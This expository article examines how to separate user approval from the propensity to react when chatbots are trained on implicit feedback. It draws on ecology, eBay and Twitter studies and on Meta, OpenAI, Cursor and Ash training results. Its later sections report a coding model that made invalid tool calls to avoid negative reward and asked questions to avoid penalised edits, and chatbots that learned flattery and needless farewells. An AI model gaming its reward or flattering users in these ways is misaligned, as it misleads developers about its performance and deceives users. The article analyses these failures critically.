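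This works because anyone who reacted on the first day must approve, so the share of them who react again on the second day is the propensity. The propensity may even differ between the days. If r₁ and r₂ are the reaction rates on each day and r₁₂ is the share of people who reacted on both, then

a = r₁r₂/r₁₂.

With more visits, MacKenzie and colleagues choose the values that make the whole record most probable. The record for a pond where volunteers heard toads only on the second of three visits has probability a(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₃). The record for a pond where they never heard any has probability a(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃) + (1 − a), because the toads may have been quiet or absent.

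Volunteers in Maryland listened at 29 wetland sites, about nine times each on average. They heard American toads at 10 sites, or 34%. MacKenzie and colleagues estimated that toads lived at 49% of the sites, with a standard error of 13 points. Spring peepers, which are small frogs, were easier to hear. Volunteers heard them at 83% of sites, and the estimate was 85%.

In simulations, five visits gave reasonable estimates when the chance of detection was at least 30% per visit, but two visits were enough only when it was at least 50%. When detection was less likely, some estimates were nearly 100%, because the data contained too little information to distinguish an empty site from one where the animals were present but not heard.

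Hearts are much rarer than toad calls. If 40% of people approve of a chatbot's answer and their propensity to react is 0.25%, a million people who each see the answer twice will produce only two or three double hearts. The formula divides by that count, so its estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

### When approvers differ

The two-day calculation also assumes that all approvers have the same propensity. Suppose instead that 80% of people approve of the photo, and that half of them react 59% of the time and the other half 16%. About 30% of people then react each day and about 15% on both days, just as before, so the formula still gives 60% approval. The log would look the same if everyone approved but 40% of people never tapped hearts on anything.

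The formula underestimates approval in these cases because people who react once tend to react readily, so their rate of reacting again is higher than the average approver's propensity. In *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity*, Hwang, Stoklosa and Chen (2022) show that ecologists make the same error when they ignore differences in how easy a species is to detect. If each person's propensity stays the same on both days, the photo's hearts are consistent with approval rates from 60% to 100%.

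Researchers who estimate the size of hidden populations from overlapping lists face the same problem. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) covers a model in which each individual has their own probability of appearing on a list, and that probability is the same for every list. If hearts worked this way, as many people should react only on the first day as only on the second. A log could show that these counts differ, but if they matched, we still wouldn't know how much propensities vary. More days would tell us more about people who sometimes react, but no number of days could distinguish an approver who never reacts from a disapprover.

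The error goes the other way when reacting once makes people less likely to react again. For example, few people want to heart the same photo twice. Suppose 60% of people approve and approvers react half the time, except that those who reacted on the first day are only 25% likely to react on the second. The reaction rates are then 30% and 22.5%, 7.5% of people react on both days, and the formula gives an approval rate of 90% instead of 60%.

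Mistaken reactions cause a further error. If the 40% who dislike the photo each tapped the heart by accident 5% of the time, the formula would give 68% approval instead of 60%. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (2011) points out that ecologists' methods have mostly dealt with missed animals and less with records of animals that weren't there.

### Ratings from both sides of a sale

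On eBay, the buyer and the seller could each rate a sale. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, used this to estimate what silent traders thought. They collected ratings from 51,062 rare-coin auctions held between April and September 2002. Buyers left a rating in 68% of the sales and sellers in 77%, and both stayed silent in 12%. About 99% of the ratings on each side were positive.

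Dellarocas and Wood suspected that dissatisfied traders were keeping quiet, partly because they feared a bad rating in retaliation. In their general model, any outcome can lead to any rating or to silence. Each trader's report depends only on that trader's own outcome, but the two traders' outcomes may be related. Dellarocas and Wood prove that this model is never identifiable, however many kinds of rating the site offers. With two outcomes and two ratings, for example, there are 11 unknowns and only 8 independent equations.

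The model becomes identifiable if each outcome has its own rating and traders either report their outcome truthfully or stay silent. With two outcomes, these assumptions reduce the number of unknowns to seven.

Some invented figures for 10,000 sales illustrate why this is enough.

| Seller's report | Buyer positive | Buyer negative | Buyer silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4,200 | 300 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
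| Negative | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Silent | 1,600 | 400 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Let b₁ be the probability that a satisfied buyer leaves a rating and b₀ the probability that a dissatisfied one does. As with thumbs up and thumbs down, dividing each kind of rating by its probability gives the number of buyers who held that opinion, and in every row the two numbers must add up to the total:

4,200/b₁ + 300/b₀ = 6,000
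200/b₁ + 300/b₀ = 1,000.

These equations are linear in 1/b₁ and 1/b₀. Subtracting one from the other gives 4,000/b₁ = 5,000, so b₁ is 80%, and b₀ is then 40%. Buyers left 6,000 positive ratings in all, so 7,500 buyers, or 75%, were satisfied. The raw share of positive ratings was 86%.

The seller's report acts as a shadow variable, so the method works only if the two traders' outcomes are related. As a check, the row with silent sellers gives 1,600/0.8 + 400/0.4 = 3,000, the expected total.

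### What the silence on eBay implies

eBay had three kinds of rating, so Dellarocas and Wood used three outcomes. A positive rating stood for satisfaction, a neutral one for mild dissatisfaction and a negative one for severe dissatisfaction. Buyers' written comments roughly support this. Half of the neutral comments were about the quality of the item and only 7% about items that never arrived, while 40% of the negative comments were about items that never arrived. But another 35% of negative comments were about quality, so buyers didn't all draw the line between mild and severe in the same place.

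| Method | Share of buyers who were satisfied |
|---|---|
| Share of posted ratings that were positive | 99% |
| Worst-case bounds | 67% to 99% |
| Model in which each trader reports independently | 81.5% |
| Model with timing and reciprocity | 78.9% |

According to the simpler model, 17.4% of buyers were mildly dissatisfied and 1.1% were severely dissatisfied. Satisfied buyers left a rating 82% of the time and severely dissatisfied ones 41%, but mildly dissatisfied ones less than 2%. Nearly all the unreported dissatisfaction is therefore mild. The estimate of mild dissatisfaction is based on a few neutral ratings and many missing ratings.

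We didn't need the row with silent sellers in the invented example, but the estimates from the real data depend heavily on it because sellers posted fewer than 300 neutral and negative ratings. Buyers stayed silent in 26% of the sales that sellers rated positively and in 52% of those that sellers didn't rate. If all traders had been satisfied and had decided independently whether to leave a rating, we would expect both to have stayed silent in about 1,900 sales, given the number of sales with only one rating. Both stayed silent in 6,026 sales, and in the model the excess arises because many of these pairs were mildly dissatisfied.

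Both sides may have stayed silent after good sales for other reasons. eBay counted several ratings from the same partner as one, so regular trading partners had little reason to keep rating each other. Some traders may also have waited for the other side to go first. In either case, the model would underestimate satisfaction.

### How reciprocity broke the model and timing repaired it

Traders on eBay could see the rating they had received before posting their own, so they could reciprocate a good or bad rating. The simpler model rules this out, but Dellarocas and Wood allowed for it by letting the second trader's probability of reporting depend on the first trader's rating.

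This breaks the identification argument. In the invented sales, we could solve for b₁ and b₀ because they were the same in both rows. If a seller's rating changes how readily buyers respond, each row has its own pair of probabilities, so there are four unknowns but only two equations. A buyer who stays silent after a negative rating might be dissatisfied too, or might be satisfied but withholding praise. Recording who rated first raises the number of distinct patterns in the eBay data from 16 to 25, but there are now 33 unknowns.

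Dellarocas and Wood restored identification by using the number of days each trader took to post. Delays carry information about outcomes because a good sale ends when the money and coins arrive, while a bad one may involve weeks of argument. The model assumes that the delays for each outcome follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that receiving a rating multiplies the trader's rate of posting by a fixed factor from then on.

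Sellers post at different times, so on any given day some buyers have received a rating and others haven't. Buyers' behavior before they receive a rating shows how readily they would have posted anyway. If satisfied buyers post much faster once they have a rating, the model attributes the difference to reciprocity. The data are now a distribution of posting times for each pattern instead of 25 numbers, which is enough to estimate all the model's unknowns.

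A positive rating from the seller made satisfied buyers post an estimated 3.3 times as fast, and mildly dissatisfied ones about a third as fast. It made severely dissatisfied buyers post 2.5 times as fast, perhaps because a seller who had already posted could no longer retaliate. A negative rating from a buyer made severely dissatisfied sellers post five times as fast. The estimated share of satisfied buyers fell to 78.9% (95% confidence interval: 78.3% to 79.6%).

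That interval covers only sampling error. Dellarocas and Wood checked numerically that no nearby values fit the data as well as their estimates, but the result depends on the assumed distribution of delays and on the assumption that only reciprocation links the timing of the buyer's rating to the seller's. They suggest that payment by check delayed both traders' ratings, since the seller had to wait for the money and the buyer for the coins. Some buyers may therefore have posted soon after the seller because the coins had just arrived, and the model would wrongly count this as returning a favor.

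Both models also assume that traders never praise a sale they disliked. Dellarocas and Wood argue that strangers who will probably never trade again have nothing to gain by lying. But if people return favors as readily as the estimates suggest, some mildly disappointed buyers may have praised sellers who praised them first. The models would count those buyers as satisfied, and even the worst-case lower bound of 67% would be too high. Dellarocas and Wood find their figures more believable than 99%. They are probably right, but nobody asked the buyers who left no feedback whether they were satisfied.

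### Three signals

We can drop the assumption of truthful reports if we have a third signal. Suppose a log records whether each user copied an answer, saved it and said thanks. Approvers and disapprovers may both do any of these things, but at different rates. The crucial assumption is conditional independence, which means that within each group, users who do one of these things are no more or less likely than the rest to do the others.

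With two signals there are five unknowns (approval and the rate of each signal in each group), but the log provides only three independent numbers. With three signals there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) uses a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to show that three yes-or-no signals are enough to identify two hidden groups, except in special cases, such as when a signal is equally common in both groups.

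To see how this works, score each signal 1 if the user gave it and 0 if not, and subtract its overall rate. Let C₁₂ be the average product of the scores for signals 1 and 2, and T the average product of all three. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the differences between approvers' and disapprovers' rates. If approval is the only link between the signals, then

C₁₂ = a(1 − a)d₁d₂
T = a(1 − a)(1 − 2a)d₁d₂d₃,

with matching formulas for C₁₃ and C₂₃. We can combine them so that the differences cancel:

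T²/(C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = (1 − 2a)²/[a(1 − a)].

Everything on the left comes from the log. Suppose 80% of users approve, with these rates:

| | Approvers | Disapprovers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the answer | 40% | 10% |
| Save it | 30% | 10% |
| Say thanks | 20% | 10% |

The left side is then 2.25, and the equation has two solutions, 80% and 20%. Both describe the same two groups with the names swapped, so we need to know something else to choose between them, such as that approvers copy more than disapprovers do.

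We can't tell from the log what distinguishes the groups. Suppose approval has no effect on any of these actions, but 80% of users interact a lot and 20% interact little, at the rates in the table. We would see the same log and wrongly conclude that 80% of users approve. Conditional independence fails here because, among users with the same opinion, those who copy are more likely to say thanks.

We could try to allow for both differences by dividing users into four groups, based on whether they approve and whether they interact a lot. Allman and colleagues show that five yes-or-no signals are generally enough to identify four groups. But the signals would still have to be independent within each group, and we would have to decide which groups approved. Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns isn't a reliable way to tell how many signals we need. A known example with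 three groups and four yes-or-no signals has 14 unknowns and 15 independent numbers in the data, yet infinitely many sets of values fit.

The classic use of this idea is Dawid and Skene's (1979) *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which estimates how often different observers make mistakes when recording facts about patients, without knowing the true answers. The algorithm uses the current error rates to work out how likely each possible answer is for each patient, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats both steps.

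Observers who examine the patient separately may make nearly independent mistakes, though an unusual patient could mislead all of them in the same way. They are also judging something that has a single true answer, and approval may not have one. If one user likes a chatbot's joke and another doesn't, neither is mistaken. Combining reactions from different people can at best recover some shared quality of the joke. To learn how many people liked it, we need several signals from each person, and these are the signals most likely to be correlated, because the same person's habits can affect all of them.

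### An anchor on Twitter

Twitter lets users click "See less often" on a notification about a tweet. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) assumed that nobody who clicks it values the notification. They used the click as an anchor, a behavior whose meaning the researchers think they know, to infer how other behaviors relate to value.

A simplified version of the calculation illustrates how this works. Suppose 10% of all users reply to a tweet, but only 2% of those who click "See less often" do. If the people who click are typical of everyone who didn't value the notification, then 2% of that whole group reply. For any behavior, Bayes' rule then gives

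P(not valued, given the behavior) = (1 − a) × (rate among those who clicked "See less often")/(overall rate).

If half of users value the notification, the probability that someone who replied did not value it is 0.5 × 2/10, or 10%. The probability that they did value it is therefore 90%.

The calculation needs *a*, the overall share of valued notifications, and the anchor doesn't supply it. Milli and colleagues set it to 50%. They argue that this choice matters little for their purpose, because changing it only rescales the scores. In the formula, the behaviors rank in the same order for any value of *a* below 100%. But the method still assumes the level of approval instead of estimating it.

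The key assumption is that the anchor is independent of the other behaviors once we know whether the user valued the notification and whether they had opened it. Milli and colleagues included opening because they found that people often look at a tweet before deciding to see less of its kind. When they left out the link between opening and the anchor, most behaviors seemed to be evidence against value. When they assumed that all behaviors were independent given value, nearly all the estimated probabilities were negative, and they had to set them to zero.

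The full model, fitted to three days of data from millions of users, gave more sensible results. A click on the notification implied a 65% chance that the user valued it, and a reply implied a 93% chance. Spending a long time in the app implied a 91% chance if the user had entered through the notification, but only 64% if they were already in the app.

These figures also depend on a rough estimate of how a notification's value to users affects whether they open it. Milli and colleagues compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may raise the click rate for reasons other than value.

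The independence assumption could fail because users who click "See less often" are probably more annoyed than other users who didn't value the notification. If annoyed users reply angrily more often, the model will overestimate how often users who didn't value the notification reply, and so undervalue replies as a sign of approval. If clicking makes users move on without replying, the model will make the opposite errors.

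Milli and colleagues considered using the "Favorite" button as a positive anchor but noted that people also use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely.

Even a perfect anchor wouldn't show whether people prefer a chatbot's answers or its farewells. The Twitter model assumes that users who value a notification and open it are equally likely to retweet it regardless of its topic. A similar model of hearts would assume that people who approve of a message are equally likely to heart it whether it is an answer or a farewell, and we don't know if that is true. Milli and colleagues tested their model by checking that the behaviors came out in a plausible order. They recommend comparing such scores with surveys of what users value, which would be a more direct test.

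### Do people come back?

People may return to a site because it was useful or because they can't resist it. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose separating these motives by how long their effects last. They assume that an impulsive session, such as an evening of clickbait, raises the chance of a return briefly, while a useful session raises it for longer.

Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each visit temporarily raises the rate of later visits. A visit at time t′ adds

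α₁β₁exp(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂exp(−β₂(t − t′))

to the rate at time t. Here α₁ is the expected number of extra visits due to impulse and α₂ the number due to utility, meaning how far the session served the person's long-term goals. Both depend on what the person saw. β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade, and the model assumes that β₁ is larger.

If we wait long enough, nearly all the remaining effect comes from utility. In most of Agarwal and colleagues' simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after two units of time the impulse effect has fallen to 0.03% of its starting value and the utility effect to 14%. We can therefore measure the utility effect from late returns, extend its curve back to the start, and attribute the rest of the early returns to impulse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two effects are identifiable if they fade at different speeds and the person sees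 a sufficiently varied mix of items.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on data they had generated from the model. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the estimates of what the simulated user found useful or tempting were very inaccurate. The estimates improved as the gap between the speeds grew, but the experiment used about a million visits by one user. They suggest that a platform could pool data from people who behave alike. Recommendations based on the estimated utility came close to the best possible result, while recommendations that mixed utility with impulse did much worse when the two conflicted.

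The separation depends entirely on the assumption about speed. A habit can last for years without doing the person any good, and the model would count its slow-fading effect as utility. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addiction for this reason, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested the model on a real platform. They cite evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to go together.

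The proof also requires that what people see be independent of when they visited before. Recommender systems usually violate this, because they choose items using people's past behavior. Other influences on visits can also cause errors in the model. A student with an exam in two weeks may look at study guides and come back every day until the exam, and the model could attribute those visits to the guides instead of the exam.

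With chatbots, the need for help has an even stronger influence on how often people return. Someone may return ten times in an afternoon because a chatbot keeps getting their code wrong, but may have no reason to return that week if it fixes the code on the first try.

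## What happened when chatbot developers trained on users' reactions?

The chatbots drew more reactions, but some also picked up habits such as needless farewells and flattery. The developers' published figures don't show how much of the increase came from people liking the answers more.

### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to add a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained on these hearts.

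The developers collected a million examples, each with a message, up to ten earlier turns of conversation, and a label of 1 if the message got a heart or 0 if it didn't. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled examples with hearts to make up 10% of the total. They then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict the label. Given one message with a heart and one without, P[Love] scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

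Oversampling multiplies the odds of a heart by about 110 for every message, which makes training easier and leaves the ranking of messages unchanged. But a label of 0 still doesn't mean that the user disliked the message. If 60% of users approved of a typical message, users would have liked about 540,000 of the 900,000 messages labeled 0.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot. In all three, a helpfulness score learned from paid annotators' comparisons had a weight of 0.7 and a safety score had a weight of 0.3. They differed only in the weight on P[Love]. In a live test, Meta assigned users to the versions at random and counted hearts on at least a million prompts for each version.

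| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that drew a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller increase in hearts is barely distinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 19%. The interval for the larger increase is 19% to 37%. Both intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user can send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is greater.

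The helpfulness and safety figures come from offline tests on fixed prompts. Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. On the usual scale for models of this kind, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time.

### Splitting the increase in hearts

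If the original version has approval a and propensity e, and the new one has a′ and e′, then

s′/s = (a′/a) × (e′/e).

The change in hearts is the change in approval times the change in propensity. Because Meta assigned the versions at random, we know that the training caused the change in hearts, but we can't tell how much of it came from approval and how much from propensity. When a company randomizes a request to rate an answer, approval cancels because both groups get the same answers. Here the training changed the answers, so neither factor cancels.

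Suppose 60% of users approved of the original version's messages. At least three explanations fit the 28% increase.

| Explanation | Approval | Propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Users like the new version more | 60% → 77% | 0.167% → 0.167% |
| Users like both equally | 60% → 60% | 0.167% → 0.213% |
| Users like the new version less | 60% → 48% | 0.167% → 0.267% |

Approval rose only if the propensity to react rose by less than 28%. Han and colleagues found that the new versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some people probably like a cheerful chatbot more, while others may send a heart just to return the friendliness of a message.

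Shorter conversations could also raise the figure. Meta counted hearts per message, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. If the typical conversation shrank from 10 messages to 7.8 and users left as many hearts per conversation as before, hearts per message would rise by 28%.

A new version can also change what people ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two chatbots that draft emails. One is at least as good as the other at both routine and difficult emails, but its excellent first drafts encourage users to bring it harder tasks. Its overall success rate is therefore 81%, compared with 87% for the other. Similarly, a version that attracts more casual chat could get more hearts even if approval and propensity stay the same for each kind of message.

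### Why the chatbot said goodbye

In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message. This ratio is the same as in the invented example of farewells and answers, and just as ambiguous. However, Han and colleagues observed that users generally leave hearts as a closing note, which suggests that the propensity to react is higher at the end of a conversation.

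The word "bye" explains little of the 28% increase in hearts. If the share of messages containing it rises from 0.72% to 2.8%, and those messages get twice as many hearts as others, total hearts should rise by about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, such as the cheerful tone or closing lines that don't use the word.

The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Most farewells in a log come at the end of a conversation, often after the user has got what they wanted. P[Love] learned to score farewells highly, and training then produced them in places where few users had ever seen one. Even if we could perfectly separate approval from the propensity to react in the logged hearts, we would learn little about what people think of a goodbye in the middle of a conversation.

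Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. This would probably stop the absurd goodbyes, but it wouldn't show whether the remaining hearts came from approval or from a propensity to react.

### Predicting hearts is not measuring approval

Before training on P[Love], Han and colleagues checked how well it predicted live results by using it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions when Meta tested those versions on users. P[Love]'s predictions were also reasonably good after training. It predicted increases of about 18% and 33%, and the live test found 9.7% and 28%.

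This is useful to a company that wants to know whether a new version will get more hearts. Han and colleagues also call hearts "a solid proxy for user satisfaction", but the correlation can't show that. P[Love] predicts the reaction rate s(x), and every way of splitting s(x) into approval and propensity gives the same predictions. If users had liked all ten versions equally, but some versions had ended more conversations with a friendly goodbye, the correlation could have been just as high.

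In another experiment, they took a public dataset in which annotators had chosen between pairs of answers, kept one answer from each pair, and labeled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs. But every 0 in this dataset stood for an answer that an annotator had judged worse, whereas a 0 in the log of hearts usually means that the user did nothing. The experiment therefore didn't test training on hearts, though it seems to support it.

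Han and colleagues also found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

### Do people who leave hearts come back?

Meta's main evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction is that people who leave them are more likely to keep using the chatbot. Han and colleagues measured the share of messages that new users reacted to on their first day, and checked whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for several factors, including how many prompts each person sent on the first day.

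| A 10-point rise in the share of messages with | Change in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| A heart | +8% |
| A thumbs up | +5% |
| A thumbs down | −7% |

The thumbs-down result is the best evidence in Meta's favor. If reactions reflected only how readily people press buttons, and people who press them readily were also more likely to stay, thumbs down would be associated with higher retention. They are associated with lower retention, so reactions probably contain some information about approval.

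However, this evidence comes from comparing users, whereas training relies on comparisons between messages. Even if satisfied users leave more hearts than dissatisfied ones, both may be more inclined to heart a farewell than an answer, and a reward model trained on their hearts would then favor farewells.

The link is also so small at the scale of the live test that the extra hearts would have had almost no effect on retention, even if leaving hearts caused people to stay. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of leaving hearts. The 28% increase amounted to 0.028 percentage points, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.02% in the odds of staying.

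### Thumbs for AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel*, from another team at Meta, reaches a more cautious conclusion about reactions. It covers 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether users would continue a conversation, leave a heart, give a thumbs up or thumbs down, or write feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs up largely matched those of a model trained on annotators' preferences, so these signals weren't just noise.

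But the team found several biases that made thumbs ratings unsuitable for direct optimization. Users tended to rate final answers but not early clarifying replies, which led models trained on thumbs to favor long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "have a good night" are common. In both cases, the propensity to react seems to depend on when a message comes.

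A model could also predict reactions by recognizing the task without judging the answer, because the ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between tasks. The models relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed before the latest message. A thumbs up from an already satisfied user may express real approval of something the chatbot wrote earlier. Knowing the propensity to react wouldn't correct this, because the log attaches the approval to the wrong message.

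The team therefore used these predictions to help choose training data rather than as rewards in reinforcement learning. They generated several candidate answers to each prompt and used the predictions of whether users would continue and whether they would give a thumbs up as additional scores when choosing which answers to train on. This limits the damage from a biased score, because the score can only select from answers that existing models produce.

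They also cite the failure of their twelfth version. A reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from the public, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, engagement among active users was 2.9% lower. The team blames overfitting to the reward model, whose main component came from annotators' preferences. The failure is therefore evidence against optimizing too hard for any learned score, more than against training on reactions in particular.

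### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward flattery. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so we can't tell from it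 how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that some of its expert testers felt was slightly off, because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that, according to four employees, test users liked this version's answers better and were more likely to return every day. OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

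This is evidence about approval more than propensity. OpenAI's live tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but also usage and which of two answers people prefer when they see both. If people chose the flattering answers and came back for more, they probably did like them at the time. Methods meant to correct for propensity, such as the one Wang and colleagues propose for copying, would leave that preference in place. A perfect correction would give the developer a more accurate measure of how much people enjoy flattery.

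Other evidence suggests that people often want this kind of answer. When Sharma and colleagues examined conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's view of reality, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. Most of the users sought validation and built on what Claude told them. To avoid rewarding such validation, developers have to aim for something other than approval in the moment, such as approval on reflection.

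Meta faced a similar problem with refusals. P[Love] gave some appropriate refusals low scores because users seldom react positively to being refused. Many of those users may really have disapproved, so the scores could measure approval accurately and still be bad for training.

After the release, ChatGPT's most vocal users complained that the new version was absurdly flattering. Public complaints, like hearts, leave out everyone who stays silent, so they don't show that most users disliked it. The complaints and the favorable test results could both be accurate.

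### When training changes what gets recorded

Training can also affect which failures appear in the record. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Composer, a coding model that the software company Cursor retrains on users' responses, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Composer opens files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward.

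Suppose a model fails 200 of 1,000 tasks and produces a broken call on 100 of those 200. If the developers discard the broken calls, its recorded success rate rises from 80% to 89%, although it has completed no more tasks. The developers fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Users would have seen fewer edits overall, including fewer bad ones. The developers noticed because they were tracking how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward.

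Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work when the feedback comes from real users, who are trying to get something done. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. But both tricks raised the reward without giving users more of what they wanted. In a live test, edits by a version trained this way were 2.28% more likely to survive in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer messages expressing dissatisfaction. These results are encouraging, but a model that avoided difficult edits might achieve them too.

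Flattery can likewise hide signs that something is wrong. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They first tested different rewards on simulated users. Rewarding only the user's agreement raised predicted retention by 1.47 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.54 points gained by rewarding a mixture of 26 signals.

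The simulated users also expressed less distress when the reward was agreement alone. But they wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. The rate of expressed distress is again the product of the share of users who are distressed and how readily those users say so. A developer who looked only at expressed distress might have concluded that flattery was good for users.

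The model that predicted retention had predicted the right direction in 86% of comparisons where both the simulation and the live test found a significant change. But one training method raised predicted retention by 7 points while producing a chatbot that repeated a piece of filler text.

Zhu and colleagues chose the mixture of 26 signals for a live test, with about 6,700 users in each group. It raised the share of users who returned after a day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned after a week by 2.6 points. Users also expressed more appreciation and reported more insights. Because the test was randomized, the new training probably caused the extra visits, but return visits alone don't show that the chatbot was helping.

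## Do reward models built to correct for the propensity to react recover approval?

Nobody has yet shown that these reward models recover approval when reactions are the only data. The most relevant method, ImplicitRM, has been proved unbiased, but the proof takes as given a quantity that a log of reactions doesn't include. Its tests used simulated users who were all equally likely to copy an answer they liked.

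### How ImplicitRM works

ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sorts users into four groups by whether they liked an answer and whether they were disposed to act.

ImplicitRM trains two small neural networks. A larger language model converts each prompt and answer into a numerical summary, which both networks take as input. The preference estimator outputs â(x), its estimate of approval, and later serves as the reward model. The propensity estimator outputs ê(x), its estimate of the propensity to react.

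Training alternates between two steps. The first estimates which group each user belongs to. Anyone who copied the answer liked it and was disposed to act. For a silent user, the probabilities are

liked it, not disposed to act: â(1 − ê)/(1 − âê)
disliked it, disposed to act: (1 − â)ê/(1 − âê)
disliked it, not disposed to act: (1 − â)(1 − ê)/(1 − âê).

The second step uses these probabilities as fractional labels and adjusts both networks to fit them. For example, if â is 80% and ê is 5%, each silence counts as 79% of an approval and 21% of a disapproval. The adjusted networks then give new group probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

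### What the proof assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that the preference estimator's training loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss we would calculate if we knew what every user thought. The proof requires the estimated group probabilities to equal the true ones.

That condition amounts to knowing approval already. Let q(x) be the true share of silent users who liked the answer. Everyone who copied it liked it too, so

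a(x) = s(x) + (1 − s(x)) × q(x).

Anyone with the correct group probabilities could work out approval from this equation and the reaction rate, without training a network at all.

ImplicitRM calculates the group probabilities from its own current estimates, and nothing in the procedure corrects a wrong split. Suppose â and ê already multiply to the observed reaction rate. The labels for the next round then average

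s + (1 − s) × â(1 − ê)/(1 − âê) = âê + â(1 − ê) = â,

so the preference estimator stays where it is. For a reaction rate of 10%, training can stop at 50% approval and a 20% propensity, or at 100% and 10%.

The two networks also have the same design and inputs, so they are interchangeable, like the two curves in the double logistic model. One of them is the reward model only because the developers named it that.

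### How the starting values decide the split

In a simplified version of the procedure, each kind of answer has its own â and ê, and every round moves both all the way to their new labels. Each round then multiplies 1 − â and 1 − ê by the same factor, (1 − s)/(1 − âê), so the ratio of 1 − â to 1 − ê never changes. The data therefore determine only the product of the two estimates, while the split between them depends on the starting values.

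Take the earlier figures for copying, where 10% of users copied the factual answer and 4% copied the conversational reply.

| Starting approval and propensity | Final approval of the factual answer | Final approval of the conversational reply |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 32% | 20% |
| 80% and 50% | 66% | 63% |
| 50% and 80% | 15% | 6% |
| True approval | 50% | 80% |

The estimates in the first three rows all reproduce the copying rates exactly and rank the factual answer first. Since the ratio is fixed, â and ê can only rise or fall together, so if both kinds of answer start from the same guess, the one with more copies always gets the higher estimate of approval. This version of the method changes the levels but not the misleading ranking.

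The real networks share what they learn across answers, start from random weights and update them in small steps, so their results could differ. But the copies fit equally well either way, so any improvement in the ranking would have to come from how the networks generalize.

### What the simulation tested

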